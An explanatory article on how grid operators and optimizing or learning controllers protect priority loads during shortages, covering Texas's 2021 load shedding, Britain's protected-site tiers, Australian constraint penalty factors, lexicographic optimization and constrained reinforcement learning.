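Optimizing software could end the rotation of outages even when the priority list is short. If the software minimizes switching operations, which wear out equipment, its best solution is to disconnect 300 megawatts of demand on the first day and leave the same customers off. This would pass a check of the priority guarantee because the hospitals keep their power, but nearly a third of the area would go without power for days. To prevent this, engineers need a separate constraint on how long any customer can be off.

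### Texas and its gas supply

In February 2021, Winter Storm Uri led to the largest controlled load shedding in US history, according to *Extreme Weather Reliability and Compliance* by Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in the state. A joint inquiry by NERC and FERC, the US energy regulator, reported in November 2021 that ERCOT ordered cuts of up to 20,000 megawatts and that the cuts lasted almost three days. More than 4.5 million people lost power. The grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for over four minutes, and many power stations could have disconnected if it had stayed there for nine. The lowest reading was 59.302 hertz, just above the 59.3 at which the first relays would have opened.

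Some utilities could not rotate the cuts because ERCOT had ordered them to shed so much load that they had already switched off nearly every circuit without critical customers or relays. This left them close to the last row of the table. Some homes had no power for days in freezing weather, while others never lost it.

The shedding also contributed to the shortage it was meant to relieve. Gas-fired power stations depend on wells, processing plants and compressors, many of which run on electricity from the grid. The inquiry found that most of the gas production and processing facilities it surveyed had no protection from load shedding. It attributed a little over a fifth of the decline in gas production to power losses at gas facilities, and about twice as much to freezing equipment and other weather effects. Fallen lines caused some of those power losses, so the figures don't isolate the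 effect of the ordered cuts. FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards EOP–011–4 and TOP–002–5* notes that fuel problems at gas-fired stations were the second-largest cause of generation outages.

If a utility's list of sites to disconnect last omits a compressor that supplies gas to a 300-megawatt power station, the utility might disconnect the 10-megawatt feeder that powers the compressor. The shortage would then grow by 290 megawatts once the station ran out of gas. Software that followed the list perfectly would make the same mistake.

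The Texas Legislature responded within months with *Tex. Utils. Code Section 38.074* (2021), which calls for rules that give designated gas facilities priority during load shedding and lets utilities decide which of those facilities come first when circumstances require it. Another of the Legislature's provisions, *Involuntary and Voluntary Load Shedding*, allows the regulator to examine after each event whether utilities followed the plans they had filed.

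In February 2024 FERC approved EOP-011-4, NERC's revised national standard for emergency operations. According to FERC, the standard requires transmission operators to identify and prioritize gas facilities essential to grid reliability. It now also applies to local distribution companies. Texas RE says emergency plans must now account for automatic load shedding as well as the cuts that operators order.

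The national standard bases priority on what the grid needs to run reliably. A gas compressor that feeds a power station can qualify, but a hospital normally can't, because the grid would keep running without it. Hospitals get their protection mainly from state rules and utilities' own plans. Protecting gas facilities leaves fewer circuits to share the rotating outages, but protecting the ones that supply power stations helps keep those stations running.

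### Cutting data centers first

A utility can also protect hospitals by choosing who loses power first. Large industrial sites connected directly to the transmission grid make up as much as 10 to 20% of demand at some of the larger Texas utilities, according to the Public Utility Commission of Texas. Utilities cut demand mostly by opening local feeders, so these sites can stay on while homes lose power. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, passed in 2025, gives ERCOT and the utilities more control over new large customers. Its main threshold is 75 megawatts at a single site, which covers many new data centers.

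Under the law, ERCOT can have a large customer ordered to use its backup generators or reduce its consumption if the generators can supply at least half of its demand. ERCOT must first use up the emergency services it buys on the market, except those that respond to frequency. In ERCOT's *NPRR Comments* (2025), industrial users interpret this as allowing cuts at the second level of ERCOT's emergency scale, before ERCOT disconnects ordinary customers.

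The law is weaker for other customers. During "firm load shed", when ordinary customers are also losing power, utilities must be able to curtail most customers that connect at transmission voltage after 2025. Critical industrial customers and critical gas facilities are exempt. The law ensures that a utility can switch off a new data center but does not require it to do so before cutting power to homes.

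Stricter conditions apply to some data centers that share a grid connection with an existing power station. In July 2026 the Texas regulator approved a 260-megawatt data center beside a wind farm on the condition that it disconnect completely, without payment, within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction. *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026), by the law firm White & Case, describes the dispute. Another data center at the same wind farm already had a similar obligation, so the two together must give up 525.5 megawatts, about twice the wind farm's capacity. The owners called this double-counting. The regulator answered that if only one site switched off, the other would use the wind farm's power, and none of it would reach the grid. It also rejected their argument that sudden shutdowns could damage servers.

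This could greatly reduce the time other customers spend without power. In the example with 400 megawatts protected, suppose a data center uses 200 of the other 600. If it is disconnected first, operators need to shed only 100 megawatts from the remaining 400, so the rotating customers are off a quarter of the time instead of half. But 30 minutes is far too slow to substitute for the relays, so the obligation helps only with shortages that operators see coming.

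The benefit also depends on how ERCOT calculates each utility's share of the cuts. If it counts the data center as still running, the utility may have to cut the full 300 megawatts from the 400 that remain, leaving those customers without power three-quarters of the time. ERCOT's *PRS Report* (2025) describes a proposal for large users to say in advance that they will switch off, so that the shares are calculated correctly. The July order removes the data centers from the calculation for the two local cooperatives.

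It isn't yet clear how many sites these rules will cover. The regulator adopted its wider standards for connecting large customers in September 2026 (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). A month earlier, the governor had ordered a pause on new data center connections while the state audited a queue of requests totaling 474 gigawatts.

### Britain's protected sites

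On 9 August 2019, an offshore wind farm, a gas-fired power station and many small generators in Britain stopped supplying power after lightning struck a transmission line. The regulator, Ofgem, found that the grid lost more than 1,800 megawatts, while the operator was holding about 1,000 in reserve. The frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, and the first stage of relays disconnected about 1.1 million customers. All had power again within 45 minutes.

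The relays stopped the fall in frequency, but they also disconnected Newcastle Airport. Ipswich Hospital lost power because of a fault in how its own equipment responded to the disturbance, so keeping its feeder connected would not have helped. About 60 trains stopped because their onboard software reacted to the low frequency, even though the railway's power supply was still on, and around 30 of them needed a technician to restart them.

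Britain has a detailed list of protected sites, but the rules behind it are for slower emergencies. The UK Government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code (ESEC)* (2026) leaves sudden shortfalls in generation to the system operator's other procedures. In the emergencies the code does cover, each local network divides its unprotected customers into 18 blocks, each with about 5% of demand, and disconnects them in turn for three hours at a time. If three blocks are off at any moment, each customer is without power for an average of four hours a day.

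Protected sites stay outside the 18 blocks and fall into four tiers:

| Tier | Who can qualify |
|---|---|
| 0 | Energy facilities that the grid or gas system needs |
| 1 | Sites where a power cut would soon endanger lives, such as major hospitals |
| 2 | Other essential services, such as ambulance control rooms, water plants and some data centers |
| 3 | Continuously operating factories that would suffer serious damage or take over 12 hours to restart |

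Besides belonging to a tier, a site normally has to show that it can't install standby generation or can't keep its essential service running on standby power alone, although sites in tiers 0 and 1 may be exempt from this. The site must also have its own feeder or share one with only a marginal amount of other load. If it doesn't, it can pay for its own feeder or install a generator, and in exceptional cases the government can order the network company to list it anyway. Listed sites agree to reduce their consumption to what their critical function needs, and the network company checks every two years that they still qualify.

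The code's stated reason for these conditions is to keep total protected demand manageable. The feeder test keeps neighbors off the list, and the duty to cut consumption reduces the load of the sites that remain. The code also treats data centers very differently from the Texas rules. A data center vital to essential services could be among the last to lose power in Britain, while one with large backup generators could be among the first in Texas.

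The emergency code requires only "reasonable endeavours" to keep protected sites supplied, and until recently the Grid Code, the technical rulebook for Britain's grid, could override even this. NESO's *Code Administrator Consultation GC0161* (2023) explains that the Grid Code prohibited network companies from sparing protected sites during cuts ordered by the system operator, so a company that kept a hospital on under the emergency code could break the Grid Code. According to NESO, the required timing for cuts of 20 to 40% of demand also made it impossible to use the emergency code's blocks, even where the equipment could have protected critical sites. The 2023 proposal would let companies use the protected list but, NESO noted, would not oblige them to.

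For shortages with at least eight hours' warning, the April 2026 emergency code includes a faster procedure that rotates the cuts and spares listed sites "where reasonably practicable". A British hospital's protection therefore depends partly on how quickly a shortage develops, and is strongest when the government has a day to prepare. It is much weaker when the operator has five minutes, and in the first few seconds it depends entirely on where engineers installed the relays.

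### The European code and the Iberian blackout

EU Regulation 2017/2196, the network code on emergency and restoration, requires relays in continental Europe to start shedding load when the grid's frequency falls to 49 hertz and to disconnect about half of the load by 48. Each transmission operator must also have a defense plan that lists "high-priority significant grid users" and the terms for disconnecting them. National law or the national regulator decides who is on the list. "Significant grid users" are mainly power stations and large sites connected directly to the transmission grid, so an ordinary hospital on a local feeder usually has to rely on national rules.

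On 28 April 2025, load shedding failed to prevent a blackout in Spain and Portugal. The expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, found in its factual report of October 2025 that the voltage had risen too high and that generators had disconnected one after another. As the frequency fell, relays shed load in both countries between 12:33:19 and 12:33:22, starting with pumps at hydroelectric storage plants, but the grid collapsed seconds later. Under-frequency relays shed load to correct a shortage of power, which can make high voltage worse because lightly loaded lines tend to push the voltage up.

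The order of disconnection made little difference that day, because almost everyone on the mainland lost power within a few seconds. Hospitals ran on their own generators. Portugal's transmission grid was back shortly after midnight and Spain's at about four in the morning. The EU code also requires a list of high-priority users for restoration, with terms for reconnecting them, so a site that loses power can still be among the first to get it back.

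## Why is a very large penalty not a guarantee?

A list of protected sites is a ranking, but an optimizing program compares decisions by a single number, usually a cost. To put the ranking into the program, engineers often use a **penalty weight**, the penalty applied for each unit by which a decision breaks a soft constraint. In the opening example, a penalty of 15 for refusing the emergency call was too low, and one of 25 was enough. A very large penalty, such as a million, guarantees priority for one class of problems, but real dispatch programs regularly fall outside that class.

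### When a penalty is enough

Suppose a program has to send at least $b$ megawatts to a group of hospitals. Engineers can make this a soft constraint by adding a variable $s$ for the shortfall and charging a weight $w$ for each megawatt of it:

$$\min_{x,\,s}\; C(x) + w\,s \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x) + s \ge b, \qquad s \ge 0$$

Here $x$ is the dispatch decision, which must also respect the grid's physical limits. $C(x)$ is its cost, and $h(x)$ is the power that reaches the hospitals. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) uses variables like $s$ throughout its dispatch programs. According to its *WEM Procedure Dispatch Algorithm Formulation* (2024), which covers Western Australia, these variables carry a high cost and ensure that the program can find a feasible solution. Without them, two conflicting constraints would leave the program with no solution, but power stations need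 new instructions every five minutes.

The penalty protects the hospitals only if it exceeds the constraint's **shadow price**, the amount by which the lowest achievable cost would rise if the program had to deliver one more megawatt to them. This can be far higher than the price any power station charges. Suppose station A charges \$20 per megawatt-hour and station B charges \$300, and both supply the hospitals over a network with one full line. Each megawatt from A puts 0.5 megawatts on that line, and each megawatt from B puts 0.4. To deliver one more megawatt without overloading the line, the operator has to turn A down by 4 megawatts and B up by 5. That costs $5 \times 300 - 4 \times 20 = 1{,}420$ dollars an hour. A penalty of \$1,000 is more than three times B's price, but it is below \$1,420, so the program would still leave the hospitals short. A penalty of \$1,500 would protect them.

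In a linear problem, a weight above the shadow price always works. Let $z(s)$ be the lowest cost when the program may fall short by $s$ megawatts, and let $\lambda$ be the shadow price when there is no shortfall. The first megawatt of shortfall saves at most $\lambda$, and later ones never save more than earlier ones, so $z(s) \ge z(0) - \lambda s$. Adding the penalty to both sides gives

$$z(s) + w\,s \;\ge\; z(0) + (w - \lambda)\,s$$

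If $w$ is greater than $\lambda$, any shortfall raises the total above $z(0)$, so the decision with the lowest total has no shortfall, just as if the constraint were hard.

Engineers usually fix the penalty in advance, but the shadow price changes with demand, fuel prices and faults, so the penalty has to exceed the largest shadow price that will ever occur. In the example, a fault could change how the two stations load the full line. If each megawatt from B then added 0.45 megawatts to the line instead of 0.4, the operator would have to turn A down by 9 megawatts and B up by 10 to supply one more megawatt. The shadow price would be \$2,820, and the penalty of \$1,500 would no longer protect the hospitals.

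The argument also holds only if costs change smoothly, and some decisions are all or nothing. Suppose the hospitals will be 0.1 megawatts short for an hour unless another station starts up, which costs \$10,000. With a penalty of \$50,000 per megawatt-hour, the shortfall adds a penalty of only \$5,000, so the program leaves the station off. The penalty would have to exceed \$100,000 per megawatt-hour, or \$1 million if the shortfall were ten times smaller.

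Above all, the problem has to be feasible. Otherwise the program has to break something, and the weights determine what.

### Penalties add up

Suppose a shortage forces a program to break either one high-priority constraint, with a penalty of 10, or three low-priority constraints, with a penalty of 4 each. The program breaks the high-priority constraint because 10 is less than 12. The software is working correctly and the weights are in the right order. But the engineers wanted a ranking, and because penalties add up, several low-priority constraints can together outweigh a high-priority one.

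Raising the high-priority penalty to 13 fixes this case, but a conflict with four low-priority constraints would bring the problem back, because their penalties total 16. To guarantee priority, the high-priority penalty has to exceed the combined penalties of all the lower-priority breaches that one high-priority breach could avoid. Penalties also grow with the size of the breach, so if one megawatt of hospital shortfall avoids a three-megawatt overload on a line, the program counts the overload penalty three times.

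Weights that satisfy this rule quickly become enormous. Suppose there are 100 constraints at each priority level and each can be violated by up to one unit. If the lowest weight is 1, the next has to be at least 101 and the one after that 10,201, because each weight must exceed the total penalty for violating every lower-priority constraint. With ten levels, the top weight is $101^9$, or about $10^{18}$. Standard computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so when a penalty of that size is in the total, a \$50 difference between two dispatches can disappear in the rounding, and the program can't then identify the cheaper one. Penalties in a learning agent's reward add up in the same way.

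### Australia's prices for broken constraints

AEMO also runs the National Electricity Market, which covers eastern and southern Australia. Its program there solves a linear problem for every five-minute interval. AEMO's *Schedule of Constraint Violation Penalty Factors* (2024) assigns a factor to each of 50 types of constraint. The program prices a breach by multiplying this factor by the size of the breach in megawatts and by the market price cap, the highest price allowed on the spot market. The cap has been A\$23,200 per megawatt-hour since July 2026, according to the market's rule-maker, AEMC.

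| What the constraint covers | Factor | Penalty per MWh at the current cap |
|---|---|---|
| How fast a power station can change its output | 1,155 | A\$26.8 million |
| Satisfactory network limits | 360 | A\$8.35 million |
| Balance of supply and demand in a region (load shedding) | 150 | A\$3.48 million |
| Secure network limits: stability | 35 | A\$812,000 |
| Secure network limits: overheating | 30 | A\$696,000 |
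| Reserves, for each service | 4 to 10 | A\$92,800 to A\$232,000 |

Satisfactory limits protect equipment, while secure limits keep enough margin for the grid to survive a sudden fault. In a simple conflict, the program gives up the margin before it cuts off customers, and cuts off customers before it endangers equipment.

These factors come from the June 2024 edition. *Update to Constraint Violation Penalty (CVP) Factors* (McArdle, 2025) reproduces AEMO's notice of a change that took effect in September 2025. AEMO added a constraint for times of very low demand, with a factor of 3, and changed the factors for some limits on how much energy a station can produce. The notice lists no change to the factors for load shedding or network limits. AEMO's *Policy and process documentation* includes a later edition from December 2025, so individual numbers may have changed since.

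Nearly all the factors are well above 1 so that the program will use every available power station, even one that charges the full price cap, before it breaks a constraint. But a factor of 30 doesn't ensure this when stations have only a small effect on an overloaded line. If relieving the line by one megawatt means replacing 40 megawatts of free wind power with power at the price cap, the relief costs 40 times the cap, and the program will overload the line instead because the penalty is only 30 times the cap.

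AEMO publishes the shadow price of each constraint as its "marginal value". According to AEMO's *Constraint Frequently Asked Questions*, this value can't exceed the price cap multiplied by the constraint's factor. A value close to that ceiling is therefore a warning that the program is about to break the constraint.

According to the same page, when the program can't satisfy every constraint, it breaks those with the lowest factors first. This is true when one constraint conflicts with one other, but several low factors can add up to more than a high one. AEMO's schedule allows for this, for example in its factor of 150 for load shedding. Power stations keep some output in reserve to cover faults, and the market has five services for raising output, which differ in purpose and speed. In a shortage, AEMO wants the program to give up these reserves before it cuts off customers. The five services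 have factors of 10, 9, 8, 6 and 4, which add up to 37 for one power station and 148 for four. With a factor of 150 for load shedding, the program will therefore give up all five services at four power stations before it sheds load.

For five stations the sum is 185, which is more than the factor of 150 for shedding load, so the program would shed load instead. AEMO added the service with the factor of 9 to the schedule in 2023. Without it, the other four services' factors add up to 28 per station, or 140 for five stations, and the program would not shed load. Adding a constraint near the bottom of the list therefore weakened the protection of customers, although nobody had changed the factor of 150.

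Some of the margins are very small. AEMO can order a power station to run for security reasons, and that order has to override two limits with penalty factors of 380 and 370. The order's factor is 755, which is only 5 more than their total.

The schedule also records a case in which two penalties together outweighed a third. When a power station doesn't follow its instructions, AEMO enters a constraint that sets the station's target to its actual output. Sometimes a fast-starting station was generating even though it had declared itself unavailable. The program then broke AEMO's constraint because its penalty was lower than the combined penalties for breaking two others, one on how fast the station could change its output and one on its declared availability. AEMO raised the penalty factor for its constraint from 360 to 1,160 and says that this prevents the breach in that situation. However,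 the factors for the other two are now 1,155 and 370, which add up to 1,525, so the program would still break AEMO's constraint if the alternative were to break each of the other two by the same amount.

This ranking does not distinguish hospitals from other customers. The dispatch program treats load shedding in each region as a single quantity, the megawatts of demand that go unserved, and applies the same penalty to each megawatt whether it would have supplied an operating theater or a swimming pool. The network companies decide which customers lose power. To give hospitals priority in the dispatch program itself, AEMO would need a separate quantity for their unserved demand, with its own penalty factor, and would have to check that factor against every combination of penalties that could outweigh it.

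### How often constraints give way

When AEMO's Western Australian program can't find a feasible solution, it breaks, or "relaxes", one or more constraints. AEMO publishes quarterly counts of these relaxations, counting a constraint once for each interval in which it is relaxed. *WEM Relaxed Constraints* (2025) reports 9,127 relaxations in the second quarter of 2025. About 30% of the quarter's 26,208 five-minute intervals had at least one.

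Most of these relaxations had little to do with protecting customers. Limits on how fast power stations can increase their output accounted for 8,817 of them (97%). Relaxing such a limit gives a station a target that it may not reach in time. Another 201 relaxations involved network limits, and 100 involved the minimum output that a station needs to provide reserves. None of the categories in the report covers supply to particular customers. But the figures show that constraints routinely conflict, so a program often operates outside the conditions in which a large weight is certain to work.

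The number of relaxations also varies a great deal. Ramping limits were relaxed 4,467 times in May and 89 times in June. An earlier edition of AEMO's *WEM Relaxed Constraints* (2025) covers the first quarter, when a similar share of intervals had a relaxation but network limits were relaxed 937 times, more than four times as often as in the second quarter.

Choosing the weights is difficult even for an experienced operator. AEMO changed the Western Australian penalties three times in five weeks in late 2025, according to its *Urgent Changes to the Dispatch Algorithm*. On 30 October it raised the priority of several constraints that deal with the largest sudden loss of supply or demand, because the program was breaking them when it should have reduced the size of the possible loss. AEMO's *AEPC_2025_14 Dispatch Algorithm Formulation* (2025) shows that new constraints of this kind had entered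 the program that same day. On 5 November AEMO adjusted other penalties because the program was dropping power stations that it should have kept at their minimum output. The problem remained in some cases where the possible loss involved several stations at once. On 4 December AEMO adjusted the minimum-output penalties again and returned some of the penalties changed in October to their earlier values.

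### Solving in stages

The alternative is to set no exchange rate between the protected class and everything else. A **lexicographic order** does this by ranking any gain on the first aim above all gains on the later ones. Dictionaries order words this way, putting every word that starts with "a" before any word that starts with "b", whatever the remaining letters are.

A program can apply this order by solving the problem in stages. It first finds the most protected service $P(x)$ that any permitted decision $x$ can deliver. It then minimizes the cost $C(x)$ among the decisions that deliver that much:

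$$P^* = \max_{x \in X} P(x), \qquad \text{then} \qquad \min_{x \in X} C(x) \;\; \text{subject to} \;\; P(x) \ge P^*$$

$X$ is the set of physically possible decisions. Suppose a region has 250 megawatts available, protected sites need 80, and other sites need 300. If the network can carry the power, the first stage finds that all 80 protected megawatts can be served. The second stage then divides the other 170 as cheaply as possible, but it can't take any power from the protected sites. In the earlier conflict between one high-priority constraint and three low-priority ones, the first stage would keep the high-priority constraint, no matter how many low-priority ones were added later.

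Each extra level of priority needs another stage, so Britain's four tiers of protected sites would need four stages before the program optimized for cost. This takes more computing time, but operators already solve some intervals more than once. AEMO runs a second pass for fast-starting stations in Western Australia, and it reruns its programs after a solution violates a constraint, to remove the penalties from market prices. Engineers still have to give the program a separate figure for protected demand, and the second stage needs a small tolerance for rounding.

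For any single linear problem, a large enough penalty weight gives the same answer as solving in stages. The first stage finds a decision that delivers $P^*$, so the second stage is feasible and the constraint $P(x) \ge P^*$ has a finite shadow price. The weight only has to exceed that shadow price. But the engineer learns this threshold only by solving the problem, and it may be different five minutes later.

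No weight works for every problem. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that when the quantities are continuous, no single score can represent a lexicographic order. Suppose a formula did score every combination of protected service and cost, with better combinations scoring higher. At any given level of service, a cheap dispatch would score higher than an expensive one, leaving a gap between the two scores. Every gap on the number line contains a fraction. Since more service always beats less, the gaps for different levels of service can't overlap, so each level would have its own fraction. But a continuous scale has more points than there are fractions, so no such formula exists.

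If quantities can be arbitrarily small, then whatever the penalty weight, the program will sometimes give up protected service to reduce other costs. At a million dollars per megawatt-hour, it will leave one kilowatt of hospital demand unserved for an hour if serving it costs more than \$1,000. Real programs round their numbers, so a large enough weight does exist in principle. If they measure service in whole kilowatts and total costs can vary by \$10 million, the weight has to exceed \$10 million per kilowatt, about 3,000 times AEMO's current penalty for load shedding.

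### The problem of tiny risks

A strict order can cost far too much when the first aim is a probability, because the program can nearly always improve it a little. If the first aim is to maximize the chance that hospitals keep their power for the next hour, starting another reserve station might raise that chance from 99.9999% to 99.99991%, and one more might add a little less. A staged program would start every station that helped at all, whatever the cost, and would use the efficiency metric only to choose between decisions that were exactly equally safe. This is rarely a problem when the first aim is a fixed amount of service, such as 80 megawatts for protected sites, because once the program has supplied them, everything left over is available for other uses.

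Philosophers have studied the same difficulty in ethics. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, discuss moral theories that absolutely prohibit certain acts, such as intentionally killing an innocent person. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. Nobody is certain whether the skier is doing it on purpose. If any chance that the skier is innocent is enough to prohibit shooting, the same standard will rule out many reasonable actions, because almost everything carries some risk.

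One reply is to ignore risks below a threshold. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls this "discounting" and notes that it lets absolutist theories give enough guidance when outcomes are uncertain. Smith and Jackson object that acts permissible one at a time may not be permissible together. Suppose the threshold is a 5% chance of killing an innocent person, and there are two skiers, each with a 4% chance of being innocent. Shooting either is allowed, but shooting both carries a 7.8% chance of killing at least one innocent person if the two chances are independent.

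In an optimization program, the threshold becomes a small slack $\delta$ in the second stage, which then requires only $P(x) \ge P^* - \delta$. Suppose the safest dispatch for a five-minute interval costs \$500,000 and has a one in 100 million chance of cutting off a hospital, while another costs \$20,000 and has a one in a million chance. With a slack of one in a million, the program can choose the cheaper dispatch and save \$480,000. The slack limits how much is spent on the first aim, but the second stage will use it whenever that saves money, so the hospital should treat $P^* - \delta$ as the actual promise.

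Small risks also add up, as they do with the two skiers, because a year has 105,120 five-minute intervals. If the risks are independent and the program chooses the cheaper dispatch every time, the chance of cutting off a hospital at least once in the year rises from about 0.1% to about 10%. Engineers can avoid this by setting a limit for the whole year and deriving the limit for each interval from it. To keep the yearly chance below 1%, the risk in each interval has to stay below about one in ten million, which rules out the \$20,000 dispatch as a regular choice. The program could still use it occasionally if it kept a running total of the risk and tightened the limit as the year's allowance was used up.

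## Can a learning agent be trained to keep a priority?

An engineer can also give a yearly allowance of failures to an agent that learns by trial and error. The usual framework for this is the **constrained Markov decision process**. It has the states, actions and rewards of ordinary reinforcement learning, plus a cost $c_t$ at each step, for example 1 for every emergency call that fails. The agent has to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost over a period of $T$ steps stays within a budget $d$:

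$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\right] \le d$$

Researchers often discount later costs the same way as later rewards, which can distort a limit on failed calls. With a discount factor of 0.99 per minute, a call that fails seven hours from now counts about 1.5% as much as one that fails now.

Agents can learn to stay within such a budget, at least in conditions like those they trained in. But the budget limits an average, so it is much weaker than a priority guarantee.

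### Letting the program find the penalty

The most common training method, the **Lagrangian method**, replaces the budget with a penalty weight $\lambda$ on each unit of cost. Engineers don't have to guess this weight, as they do for a dispatch program, because the training program adjusts it:

1. The agent acts for a while under its current policy, and the program estimates the expected cost $\hat J_C$.
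2. The program raises the weight if the cost is over budget and lowers it if the cost is under budget. With a step size $\eta$, the new weight is $\max(0,\; \lambda + \eta(\hat J_C - d))$.
3. The program retrains the policy to increase the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost.
4. The program repeats these steps until the weight and the policy settle.

In the overfull cell from the opening example, refusing the emergency call gains 19.98 megabits per second of throughput. If the weight starts at zero, the agent learns to refuse the call. As calls fail, the weight rises, and once it passes 19.98 the agent learns to accept them. Failures then drop below the budget, so the weight falls, and the agent may start refusing calls again. Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour (2026), in *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance*, write that Lagrangian methods oscillate like this unless extensively tuned, and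 that they frequently produce unsafe actions.

### Failures during training and afterwards

The weight rises only after calls have failed, so the method relies on some failures during training. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) notes that Lagrangian methods guarantee a constraint only on average, and only once training has converged.

Operators can avoid harming real callers by training in a simulator, but emergencies are rare, so the failure rate of emergency calls is hard to estimate. Suppose the limit allows 0.1% of emergency calls to fail and the current policy loses 0.2%. In a batch of 1,000 emergency calls, there is a 14% chance that none fails. The program would then lower the weight even though the true failure rate is twice the limit. If one request in 10,000 is an emergency call, collecting that batch takes 10 million requests. Engineers can simulate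 extra emergencies, but then they have to correct the average for the artificially high share of emergency calls.

More training doesn't always reduce violations. *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports that on a simple pendulum control task, a Lagrangian agent's violation rate was 8% at the best point in training but 43% at the end, plus or minus 49 percentage points across training runs. With a spread that wide, some runs hardly ever broke the limit and others broke it nearly all the time. The learning algorithm also matters a lot. In a power-plant scheduling task in *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), one Lagrangian method was among those with the fewest violations after about 100 rounds of training. Two others still had considerably more violations of the limits on how fast plants could change their output.

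Violations can also return when conditions change. Suppose the weight has settled at 25, and the operator then installs equipment that doubles what the four data customers can carry, from 20 to 40 megabits per second. If the agent is still learning, it will start refusing emergency calls again until the program raises the weight to about 40. If it has stopped learning, its neural network will face conditions that were not in its training, and the method does not guarantee how it will respond. *Agentic AI-RAN* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026) states that learned network controllers generalize poorly to rare events and often need retraining, but it gives this as background and does not measure it.

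### What an average allows

If a network carries a million emergency calls a year and the failure budget is 0.1%, an average of 1,000 calls a year can fail without exceeding the budget. All 1,000 could fail on the same night, which would be more than a third of a typical day's emergency calls.

Training with a penalty weight makes such a concentration more likely. An agent gains by refusing an emergency call only when the freed capacity is worth more than the penalty, which happens mostly when a cell is very crowded. An agent that uses its allowance efficiently will therefore use it on the busiest nights, such as those with a storm or a street festival, when many people may need help.

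A single year can also be far worse than the average. Stricter constraints can limit the probability of exceeding the budget, the average over the worst cases (known as conditional value at risk), or the total in every run. The table applies all four to imaginary networks that each carry a million emergency calls a year:

| Emergency calls that fail | Average of at most 1,000 | Over 1,000 in at most 5% of years | Worst 5% of years average at most 1,000 | Never over 1,000 |
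|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 every year | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 500, but 5,000 in one year out of 1,000 | Yes (505) | Yes | Yes (590) | No |
| 500, but 50,000 in one year out of 100 | Yes (995) | Yes | No (10,400) | No |
| None, but 10,000 in one year out of 10 | Yes (1,000) | No | No (10,000) | No |

A limit on the probability of a breach does not account for how bad the breach is, so it permits a year with 50,000 failures. A limit on the worst cases accounts for severity, but requires the agent to learn the whole range of possible outcomes instead of their average. Worst-case limits are still rarely used in power engineering. Hussain and colleagues, who use them to train agents to keep a local grid's voltages in balance, found only three earlier applications of the technique to power systems. Su and colleagues describe limits on probability as underexplored in the field too.

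To make a budget hold in every run, engineers can add the remaining budget to the state. The count starts the year at 1,000 permitted failures and falls by one with each failure, so the agent can learn to be more careful with 5 left than with 900. *Sauté RL* (2022), by Sootla and colleagues, uses this approach and replaces the reward with a large penalty once the budget runs out. If the penalty is finite, however, the limit is again a soft constraint. Because masts can also break down, the budget should count only failures that the agent could have avoided.

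Even this strictest version lets the agent use up the whole year's allowance on 1 January, but a priority guarantee has to hold for every decision. Su and colleagues similarly point out that most grid constraints have to hold at every instant. They classify Lagrangian training as a method that can encourage compliance but not guarantee it.

### When the best policy is a lottery

The computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári (2020) shows in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* that replacing the budget with a penalty in a single reward can fail, even when the engineer knows the right penalty weight.

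The overfull cell illustrates the problem. Suppose the same conflict between one emergency call and four data sessions occurs again and again, and the agent may refuse at most one emergency call in 1,000. It has no memory of earlier conflicts. If it always refuses the call, it breaks the budget. If it never refuses, it carries 0.02 megabits per second each time. The best policy is to refuse at random with a probability of 0.001, which stays within the budget and raises the average to

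$$0.02 + 0.001 \times 19.98 \approx 0.04$$

The two aims can be combined into one reward, throughput minus $\lambda$ for each refused emergency call. Always refusing scores best if $\lambda$ is below 19.98, and never refusing scores best if it is above. At exactly 19.98 every policy has the same score, including the one that refuses every emergency call, so no value of $\lambda$ makes the 1-in-1,000 lottery the only best choice.

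Changing the formula for the reward doesn't solve this. In an ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, at least one of the best policies never randomizes. When every policy that never randomizes is either over budget or wasteful, as in the cell, an agent that perfectly maximizes a single reward may still choose one of them. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) extends the result to a broader class of goals, which no fixed reward can express in general. It instead treats the problem as a game between the policy and a changing reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, examines which conditions a goal must meet for one reward to be enough.

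The Lagrangian method can still find the right random mixture of actions because its weight keeps moving, but the result depends on how fast the weight changes relative to the policy. Szepesvári simulated a problem with two actions in which the best policy chooses each half the time. When the weight changed more slowly than the policy, the policy kept swinging between the extremes. When the weight changed faster, the policy settled at the right mixture. He wrote that nearly all the papers he knew that used two speeds wrongly made the weight the slower of the two.

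He also notes that random decisions are hard to justify where people expect accountability. An operator would struggle to defend software that refuses a random one in 1,000 emergency callers to free capacity for data. A budget of zero avoidable refusals removes the need for randomness and matches the priority guarantee. But it leaves the agent nothing to learn about that decision, and an engineer could simply write the rule into the network.

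### Ranking the aims

Lexicographic reinforcement learning is the counterpart of solving a dispatch problem in stages. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári described an early version in 1998. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) develops a family of algorithms, including some for neural networks.

In one kind of algorithm, the agent learns two estimates for each action. For a phone network, these could be how many emergency calls the network will serve and how much data it will carry. The agent discards every action whose first estimate is worse than the best by more than a small tolerance. It then chooses the remaining action with the highest second estimate. Suppose three actions are expected to serve 99.95, 99.94 and 99 of the next 100 emergency calls while carrying 200, 260 and 400 megabits per second. With a tolerance of 0.02 calls, the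 agent discards the third action and chooses the second.

Nobody has to choose a budget, so an overly strict one can't make the problem infeasible. The agent protects as many calls as it can, even if that is only a few. It needs the tolerance because learned estimates contain errors and rarely tie exactly. But as with the slack in a staged dispatch program, small losses of protection can add up. If the discount factor is 0.99, the total loss can reach 100 times the tolerance, even when the estimates are perfect.

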